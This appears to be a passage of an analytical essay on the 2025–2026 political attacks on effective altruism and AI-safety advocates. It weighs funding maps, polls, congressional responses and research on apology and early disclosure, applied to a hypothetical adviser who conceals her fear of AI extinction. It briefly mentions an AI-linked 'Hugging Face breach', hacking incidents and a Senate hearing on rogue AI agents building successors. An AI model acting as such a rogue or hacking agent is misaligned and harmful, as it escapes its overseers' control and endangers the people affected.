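Very little of the information about money was new. Sacks had used his phrase by November 2025, when *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a billion-dollar plot had turned Americans against AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had already mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction and traced much of their money to a few donors. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the congressional fellows described earlier.

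Weiss-Blatt concluded that the groups were a top-down movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". They could disagree about the same map of grants because it shows who received money but not who took instructions.

The published spending figures also measured different things. Weiss-Blatt counted more than $1 billion spent on studying or reducing existential risk. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but its total included left-of-centre political causes and other grants. Treating the second figure as an update of the first would make the AI campaign appear to have grown almost sixfold.

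Amodei's affiliation is harder to settle. He says he isn't an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. But he once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the movement, who is now married to Daniela and works at Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in the company. These connections don't prove that Amodei is an effective altruist, but they are well documented, and a reader who learned of them only after hearing his denial might think he had been evasive.

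### The claim of a coordinated effort

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further than the maps by claiming to have found evidence of a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said the movement exploited the Hugging Face breach, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, and Coxon's resignation.

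Much of the newspaper's case consists of personal connections, some of which are weaker than they look. It links Page Hedley, whose organisation helped with the open letter, to Bankman-Fried's money through Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from an FTX fund. By the newspaper's dates, Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so Longview must have received the money more than a year before he became a director. His colleague Steven Adler is included partly because he gave to a political committee that Anthropic also funds, which shows that he shared a political aim with the company. For several others, the evidence includes an account on the movement's online forum, but people also join forums to argue against the views of regular members.

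Other links would matter more. The newspaper reports that Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent report on the breach, used to work for Coefficient Giving, and that the foundation is among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which helped produce the report. If that is right, readers have some reason to check the report's judgements. The evidence that the breach happened doesn't depend on the report, because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach themselves, though OpenAI had good reason to wish it hadn't happened.

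Links of this kind would be likely even without a plan, because AI safety is a small field with a few large donors. If a coordinated campaign would produce such links 95% of the time, and a spontaneous reaction by the same people would produce them 80% of the time, a reader who initially thought coordination was 50% likely would raise that estimate to only 54% after seeing them.

The newspaper's evidence about Coxon's announcement was new and better. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. One belonged to the chief lawyer of Encode AI, a non-profit that had also helped with the open letter, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI disaster. Coxon clearly planned his publicity. He may well have told friends when to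 look, or they could have read the interview first and then looked for the post. But arranging an interview before a resignation is much less than orchestrating two months of events, and the newspaper connects Coxon to effective altruism only through the people who promoted him.

### Nothing to confess

Coxon stated his fear of extinction in his resignation note, and Soares stated his in the title of a book. In the three-group experiment proposed earlier, their audiences would be in group C, which hears about the fear from the start. The attacks on them therefore can't show how much advocates lose when they are caught hiding that fear. At most, they show how open advocates fare when accused of something else.

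The critics also attributed two different motives to the people warning about AI. Michael blamed a deep-rooted ideology, which implies that the people warning of extinction mean it. He also said the warnings were part of a "coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit established companies, which suggests a commercial motive. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks similarly alleging "regulatory capture", in which a company seeks rules that burden its rivals. An executive could have both motives, but a commercial motive is harder to attribute to a researcher who resigns from Anthropic to give his warning.

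Some critics objected to the belief itself. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous loss, so that any chance above zero justifies almost anything, but admits that conservatives might reason the same way about risky virus research. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards's report for the Spanish news agency EFE, because in his view both let an enlightened few restrict everyone else for their own good. People had also called well-meant lies paternalistic, but Sankar made that complaint about advocates who hadn't lied. Candour would not have answered him, because he objected to what they wanted to do.

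A smaller dispute from that spring comes closer to the adviser's case. Humans First, a group campaigning for limits on AI, began as an alliance of left and right and relaunched in April as "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. A conservative publisher said someone had changed "the wrapper on a product".

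Kremer replied that Open Philanthropy's main donor had given the Center nothing for several years, and that Humans First was independent before she joined. She said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. If so, she had no hidden motive, although the people who started the project may have had a different one. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined before release. They had their own reasons, which we can't infer from the Center's old grants. A Republican voter who thought conservatives had started the movement might still have felt misled.

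### What the polls asked

On 23 September, Forlini (2026) observed in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll. The Democratic pollster David Shor published similar figures, later reproduced in thezvi, a newsletter whose author is sympathetic to the people under attack. In an October poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction.

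| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported in September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Shor, autumn | It is very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Concern about extinction may not have changed between September and October, as the attacks reached their peak, even though it was 63% in Politico's September poll and 33% in the October poll. Politico's figure includes people who thought the risk was moderate, while the October figure includes only those who called it high.

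A comparison with the years before the attacks has the same problem. In the July 2023 poll described at the start, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person can agree with that and still think the risk is small, just as most people who buy a smoke alarm think a fire at home is unlikely. Measuring whether belief in the danger changed in September would require polls that asked the same question before and after.

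The only measure Shor tracked over time was how much AI mattered to voters. He said it had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. He also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even among respondents who had just heard about the risk from China, the administration's main argument against regulation. Those respondents had not, however, considered the administration's accusation about who was paying for the warnings.

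Support for slowing AI also seems to be high. The prediction market Polymarket posted that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, citing a "new national poll" without saying who had conducted it. Without the poll's wording, it is hard to know what respondents wanted to slow, since someone who dislikes a nearby data centre might also say yes.

The October poll suggests that many people had ordinary reasons of this kind. In it, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction ranked below all the other risks, at 33%. This fits Adelstein's comment a year earlier that most people's fears about AI are not the ones the billionaires talk about, and fits less well with Sacks's theory that donors who fear extinction had manufactured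 the public's distrust. It also means that most of the support for regulation could have survived even if the attacks had discredited every effective altruist in the country.

None of these questions was about effective altruism. In the Rethink Priorities survey of early 2025, only one or two per cent of Americans could show that they knew what the movement was, so critics had to explain it to nearly everyone else before they could turn them against it. Repeating that survey would show how many people learned of the movement from the attacks and whether they believed the criticism.

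### Two pushes at once

Even if concern about AI rose in September, the attacks could still have reduced support for AI safety, because the Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were all increasing it at the same time. If these events raised support for a slowdown by 12 points and the attacks lowered it by 5, the polls would show a rise of 7 points. Forlini's observation would be correct, even though support would have been 5 points higher without the attacks.

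The attacks may have weakened support for AI safety more than it appears, because of their timing. The administration attacked the movement because concern about AI was already spreading, and that concern could have raised support even as the attacks reduced it.

The attacks may also have backfired. They brought the argument about extinction to people who had never heard it, and some of Trump's opponents may have become more worried because he told them not to be. A rise in concern fits this explanation too, so we can't tell from the national polls whether the attacks strengthened support for AI safety, weakened it or made no difference.

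The memo may have been aimed at Trump rather than the public. Curi and Caputo say that its author drafted it with Trump in mind, and Trump had called the danger a hoax more than a week before they reported on it. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird". Amodei lost access to the president because of how his views and manner struck those officials, not because anyone had caught him hiding something. The adviser was probably trying to avoid that kind of loss when she kept quiet.

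### Did the attacks work on one party?

In the October poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The 16-point gap between the parties is not good evidence that the attacks had an effect, because Democrats were more worried about AI in general. They were also 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of greater economic inequality (66% to 36%), which the attacks on effective altruism were not about, and 13 points more likely to see a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions.

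To judge the effect of the attacks, we need to know how much each party's opinion changed. Suppose that 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats saw a high risk in August. The October figures of 24% and 40% would then be rises of 4 and 14 points, and something would have held Republicans back. If the August figures were instead 14% and 30%, both parties would have risen by 10 points, and the attacks would have made no visible difference between them.

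Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that Republicans had come to distrust the people giving the warnings. Trump told Republicans directly that there was no danger, and many would believe him whether or not they had heard of effective altruism. That would be bad for AI safety advocates, but publishing their accounts wouldn't change it.

Hostility to the movement also came from Democrats and the left. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticised the movement from the left for deferring to a chosen elite and excusing the concentration of wealth. It also described the movement's opponents in the administration as "techno-fascist", so a left-wing reader could come away disliking both sides.

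A survey experiment could separate these influences. Every respondent would read the same warning from the same researcher. One group would learn nothing about his funding, a second would learn that his salary came from a donor who fears extinction, and a third that it came from an AI company that would gain from new rules. A fourth would read an official's accusation that he belonged to a coordinated campaign, and a fifth would be told only that the president called the danger a hoax. The two funding sources should have different effects. A researcher paid by the AI company resembles the consultant in the earlier study of scientific claims, who took money from the maker of the product he praised, whereas a donor who fears extinction gains nothing from a false alarm.

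None of the polls above did this, and the reports on the attacks cite no such experiment, though somebody may have run one. An experiment like this would need to be large. With 1,000 people in each group, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, the margin of error on the difference between the parties' reactions would be about 9 points, twice the margin for the whole sample. A smaller study could easily miss an effect confined to one party.

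### What lawmakers did

Some members of Congress acted before the attacks started. The Stanford Review dates the disclosure of the breach to 21 July. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill. The newspaper notes that Anthropic was among the largest contributors to both men's campaigns. It also counted 27 members of Congress who reposted Coxon's warning.

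The attacks did not stop the Republican-controlled Senate from listening to people the critics had named. A subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses including Kokotajlo and the president of METR, the research organisation whose ties to effective altruism the newspaper had described at length. According to an observer whose account thezvi reprinted, every senator there wanted new laws and tougher liability for AI developers, and one asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from building their successors. The observer was delighted, so his account may be generous. He also noted that the senators didn't necessarily go as far as discussing extinction. They had a real break-in to ask about, which they could find alarming without trusting anyone's motives.

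Individual Republicans also broke with the president. Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, called for slowing AI development while the government worked out safeguards. He also backed a one-year halt to new data centres in his state. Trump's own pollster warned candidates that week that unqualified support for data centres was a losing position, so Rogers may have been responding to voters rather than to arguments about extinction risk.

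The executive branch conceded less. Trump responded to the warnings with an agreement under which technology companies would police themselves. But he had rejected outside controls before the memo reached the White House, so the memo can hardly have changed his mind. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents, while other officials dismissed the danger as a hoax.

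Soares had the most direct experience of how lawmakers received an advocate in these weeks. He told Intelligencer, in remarks thezvi quotes, that he used to struggle to get their attention. After Coxon's resignation, he arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six turned up, asking how much time was left and what they should do. They were presumably the members most willing to listen to him, and thezvi says Democrats were especially keen on such meetings.

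## Does early disclosure or a later admission reduce the damage?

The adviser has three chances to tell the senators that she fears extinction: in her testimony, when she learns that a journalist has her essay, or after the journalist's report comes out. An advocate who keeps quiet and hopes nobody finds out is relying on the last chance. How much she risks by waiting depends on whether people who feel misled can trust her again.

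### Apologising and denying

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a video of a candidate's job interview. The interviewer told the candidate that her references had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The accusation was either that she had not known the tax rules, a failure of competence, or that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

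In the first experiment, 200 students never learned whether the accusation was true. In the second, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accounting board. The table leaves out the students who read that the board had cleared her. Both ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Accusation, and what students learned | Integrity if she apologised | Integrity if she denied it | Hiring if she apologised | Hiring if she denied it |
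|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, truth unknown | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate, truth unknown | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

While the truth was unknown, it was better to apologise if the accusation was of ignorance, and to deny it if the accusation was of deliberate wrongdoing. Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. A good accountant can make a mistake, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that she will do better. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so they take a single admission as proof that she is dishonest.

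The journalist has the adviser's essay, so the adviser is in the same position as the candidate whom the board found guilty. A denial would gain her nothing. Students rated the candidate's integrity equally low whether she had denied deliberate wrongdoing or apologised for it, and they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it. But an apology would not restore the adviser's reputation for honesty either. In a pilot study, students who had not yet heard the accusation of deliberate wrongdoing rated the candidate's integrity at 5.11, nearly twice her rating after she apologised and the board found her guilty.

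The pilot study also shows how much harm an unproven accusation can do. The same students' rating of the candidate fell from 5.11 to 2.14 when they heard the accusation, before she had responded. The adviser's colleague who studies missiles might face similar suspicion after the journalist's report, though he is hiding nothing. He should deny a hidden motive, even if an apology would be more soothing. When the board cleared the candidate of deliberate wrongdoing, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied the accusation and 3.39 if she had apologised.

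Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found in two experiments, with participants from two countries, that saying "no comment" is a poor response to either kind of accusation. It shares the weakness of an apology, which doesn't persuade people that the accused is innocent, and of a denial, which gives no sign that the accused will change.

### A misjudgement or a deliberate choice?

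Kim and colleagues point out that the candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in both versions, so her best response depended on how others framed the act. People could also frame the adviser's silence as either a misjudgment of what the committee would want to know or a deliberate attempt to withhold information.

The essay could determine whether readers think the adviser hid her motive deliberately or misjudged the situation. If she wrote that she never mentions extinction in Washington because people would stop listening, readers will see a deliberate choice. If she wrote only about chips and runaway AI, they might believe her when she says that her fear seemed irrelevant to a hearing on China. Her opponents will prefer to think she hid it deliberately, and they have a good argument. Unlike an accountant who didn't know about a tax rule, she must have known her own main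 reason for wanting the limits. Even persuading people that she misjudged the situation may not help her much, because Maxey's participants punished presidents for mistakes as severely as for deliberate misinformation.

The candidate had one accusation to answer, but the adviser faces two. She did leave out her main reason, but security was not a pretext. She could therefore admit the omission and deny the pretext, and support the denial with articles about the Chinese military that she wrote before she ever worried about AI, which she could give to the senators. Neither of Kim and colleagues' experiments tested a mixed answer like this. Its advantage is that no later evidence would contradict it.

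### Whether trust comes back

The students judged the candidate on a single day, but Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, followed 262 participants through seven rounds of a game. In each round, a participant could take $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The experimenters invented the partner and had it give back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that.

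Before the first two rounds, half the participants received notes in which their partner promised to return $12. The others had an equally greedy partner who sent no notes and so told them nothing false. Before the third round, some participants in each half received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both.

Trust recovered when the partner had been greedy but had not lied. Judging by the earnings Schweitzer and colleagues project, about 89% of participants with such a partner would eventually pass the money even without an apology or a promise, compared with about 52% of those who had received the false notes.

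A promise helped at first, but only if the partner had not lied. It raised the share of participants who passed the money in the third round by 58 percentage points after greed alone and by about 7 points after lies. In the long run it made no clear difference, because participants could see how the partner behaved. The apology had no clear effect at any stage. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest this may be because it included no explanation or offer to make up for the loss, so a fuller apology might have worked better.

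The adviser told the senators nothing false, so there is some hope that their trust in her will recover, as one group's did. If she had denied her fear when a senator asked about it, her case would be much more like that of the partner who sent the notes, and the damage could last even if everything she said afterwards was true. An advocate who can't bring herself to volunteer her fear should at least not deny it when asked.

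But the game made recovery easier than it would be in Washington. Participants always learned what their partner would have returned, even in rounds when they kept their money. A senator who stops meeting the adviser won't find out that her later warnings were correct. The adviser would do better to send his staff public documents they can check than to ask for another meeting. The players were also strangers, while some of the senators have known the adviser for years. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that betrayal does more harm in an established relationship.

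The earnings in the game show why someone might mislead people anyway. On average, a lying partner would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds and a merely greedy one $8.53, because the false notes persuaded more participants to pass. In the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round and the greedy partner $6.48, so the liar's early lead of about $7 would have disappeared by the fifth round. An advocate who cares about a single vote may think lying is worthwhile, but it is a bad choice for someone who will need the same senators for chip limits this year and safety tests next year.

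### Effective altruism's answer to its critics

After the attacks of autumn 2026, Zachary Robinson told AFP in November that he saw the scrutiny of the effective altruism movement as a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people had become curious. Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it. He said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better.

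Many of the critics had accused the movement of hiding who paid whom and who worked with whom. Explaining its ideas and values is a good answer to people who have misunderstood them, but it doesn't address that accusation. A complete list of grants, with any conditions attached, would address it more directly.

Robinson conceded that AI safety gets more emphasis in the movement than any other cause. He added that global health and development had received much more money for many years. Both statements can be true, but a critic will quote the first, and a reader who hears only the second could later feel misled.

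It is too early to judge whether this openness is working. Robinson said the movement was "on an up", and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. Attendees mostly support the movement already, so turnout is weak evidence of what senators think. One attendee, the geneticist Nadav Brandes, said that he had found the movement's focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" when it began but had since decided he was wrong. Some listeners may need similar time to change their minds, and they won't have it if an advocate mentions her fear only after a scandal.

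### Just before the journalist publishes

Suppose the journalist asks the adviser for comment on Monday and plans to publish on Wednesday. On Tuesday the adviser could ring each senator and tell him herself. Psychologists call this stealing thunder, which means revealing something damaging about yourself before somebody else does.

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested early disclosure on students acting as jurors. In the first study, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. The first version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In the second, the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third, the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second study, 148 students heard a negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the plaintiff's main witness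 revealed a damaging fact about that witness.

In both studies, the fact did less damage when the side it hurt revealed it first. The researchers' analysis suggested that revealing it made that side more credible, and that this influenced the verdict. This fits Wood's finding that speakers are more persuasive when they say something listeners don't expect from them.

A later study, *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that a lawyer didn't need to play down a damaging fact while revealing it. Jurors came to see the fact as less incriminating, and the tactic worked whether or not the other side mentioned the fact later. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) similarly reports that announcing their own bad news was effective for organisations when people weren't explicitly aware that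 the message was meant to persuade them.

This is a serious problem for the adviser's Tuesday phone calls. The journalist knows when he asked her for comment, and if he reports that she rang the senators the next day, they will see that she told them only because she had to. The calls may then earn her no credit. She could avoid this by telling the senators before any journalist takes an interest.

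The experiments are also less encouraging for the adviser because the defence lawyer revealed the damaging fact during the trial and had no earlier silence to explain. By Tuesday, she has already testified without mentioning her fear, so her call reveals both the fear and the omission. The mock trials are therefore better evidence for including the fear in her testimony than for confessing to it months later.

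Reputation may also matter. *Softening the blow* (2014), a study of companies, found that it made no difference who revealed bad news about a company with a good reputation, but other companies suffered considerably less if they revealed it themselves. If the same is true of people, a respected adviser might gain little from disclosing first, while an unknown young congressional fellow might gain a lot. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and other cultures and concluded that disclosing first may not be equally powerful everywhere, so advocates outside the West have more reason to be cautious about relying on these findings.

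### Telling senators from the start

Marketing experiments suggest that the same disclosure can have different effects before and after a message. The three experiments in *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013) used subtle product placements, in which a brand appears in a programme without any sign that it is advertising, and these made people like the brand more. People who learned of the sponsorship afterwards corrected for its influence, which removed the extra liking, but those who learned of it beforehand liked the brand as much as people who were never told.

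This suggests that late disclosure is better for a listener who wants to resist persuasion, and early disclosure is better for the adviser. A senator who knows about the adviser's fear from the start might be as open to her security argument as one who never finds out. But the evidence is mixed. Eisend and colleagues' larger analysis found that disclosure made people's attitudes to the brand less favorable on average. Boerman and van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies of labels on sponsored content and called the findings on attitudes inconclusive.

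They also found that people often don't notice such labels. If the adviser mentions extinction only in a footnote on page 14 of her written testimony, she can truthfully say later that she disclosed it, even if the senator never saw it.

Her fear is also very different from a sponsor's payment, because the senator may reject the fear itself. Some direct evidence comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and asks them to sign a public statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met signed the statement, although people had told the group that lawmakers would never sign one with such strong wording.

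She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of the largest AI companies, so the fear seems less like one lobbyist's odd belief. When some lawmakers reply that the companies are only advertising their products, she answers that scientists outside the companies have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to lose millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

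Most of the resistance she describes came from people who found AI unimpressive. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that became too dangerous. She doesn't report anyone calling the fear crazy, but she warns that lawmakers are usually too polite to say so. ControlAI asks for signatures partly for this reason. Its follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a public stance as a signal that others can verify.

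lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the number of signatures had risen to 125 by May 2026, and that nearly half of the lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed up afterwards. The post discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they invited ControlAI to comment on a draft. García Martínez also reports on the success of her own work. Exaggerating the number of signatures would be risky because they are public, but an organisation can more easily give too flattering an account of why people signed.

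Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. By lgonza's figures, the United Kingdom has about 1,400 parliamentarians and ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so most parliamentarians had never had a briefing. The signatories make up about 9% of all parliamentarians. That is a lot for a team of three, but it doesn't show that half of all lawmakers would accept the argument.

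The statement's wording also makes it easier to sign than its reputation suggests, and a lawmaker who thought extinction far-fetched could sign it in good conscience. The first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The statement itself claims that superintelligent AI would compromise "national and global security" and calls for binding regulation.

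ControlAI itself often leads with the security argument. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea writes that the organisation speaks to lawmakers "without mincing words" and describes the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Fortune (2026) introduced the campaign to its readers in the same way. So an organisation can make a security argument while being open about its fear of extinction, and if the adviser had done the same, a journalist who found an old essay by García Martínez about human extinction would have no story.

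Signing a statement is less politically risky for a lawmaker than voting for a law that hurts an industry in his constituency. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. By being open about extinction, ControlAI has won signatures and debates but not yet a law. The same is true of most young campaigns, whatever they are open about.

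None of these accounts includes a comparison group. To learn how many signatures openness loses, somebody would have to brief similar lawmakers using the security argument alone and count how many signed. ControlAI could hardly do that without hiding its motive from those lawmakers. It could instead raise extinction at the beginning of some meetings and at the end of others, and compare how many lawmakers signed.

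### How likely must exposure be?

The adviser can still work out roughly when openness is worth its price. In the invented survey described at the start, giving both reasons from the beginning cost her 5 points of support, and exposure cost her 8. If she is open, she loses the 5 points for certain. If she keeps quiet, she loses the 8 only if somebody exposes her. Silence is therefore the better gamble for her if

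chance of exposure < 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%.

If her chance of exposure is 10% a year, the cumulative chance passes 63% in the tenth year. An adviser who plans to leave politics after one hearing could therefore reasonably expect to avoid exposure, but that expectation would be unreasonable for one who plans a whole career in Washington. If the journalist publishes after the vote on the limits, she has already gained those 5 points by staying silent, and the exposure hurts her in later votes.

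The threshold depends heavily on what the audience thinks of her fear. If senators find it so strange that openness loses her 7 points, silence is the better choice unless exposure is almost 90% likely. If they now take it seriously, as the representatives who sought out Soares after Coxon's resignation evidently did, openness might lose her only 1 point, and disclosure is better whenever the risk of exposure is above about 13%. An advocate who decided to keep quiet in 2023 may be relying on an estimate of her audience that is three years out of date.

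The calculation also includes only her own losses. If her colleagues would together lose another 4 points from exposure, the threshold falls from 63% to 42%, and at a 10% chance of exposure each year, the cumulative risk passes it in the sixth year. She may never have asked her colleagues what they would prefer, though they have more reason than she does to want her to speak early.
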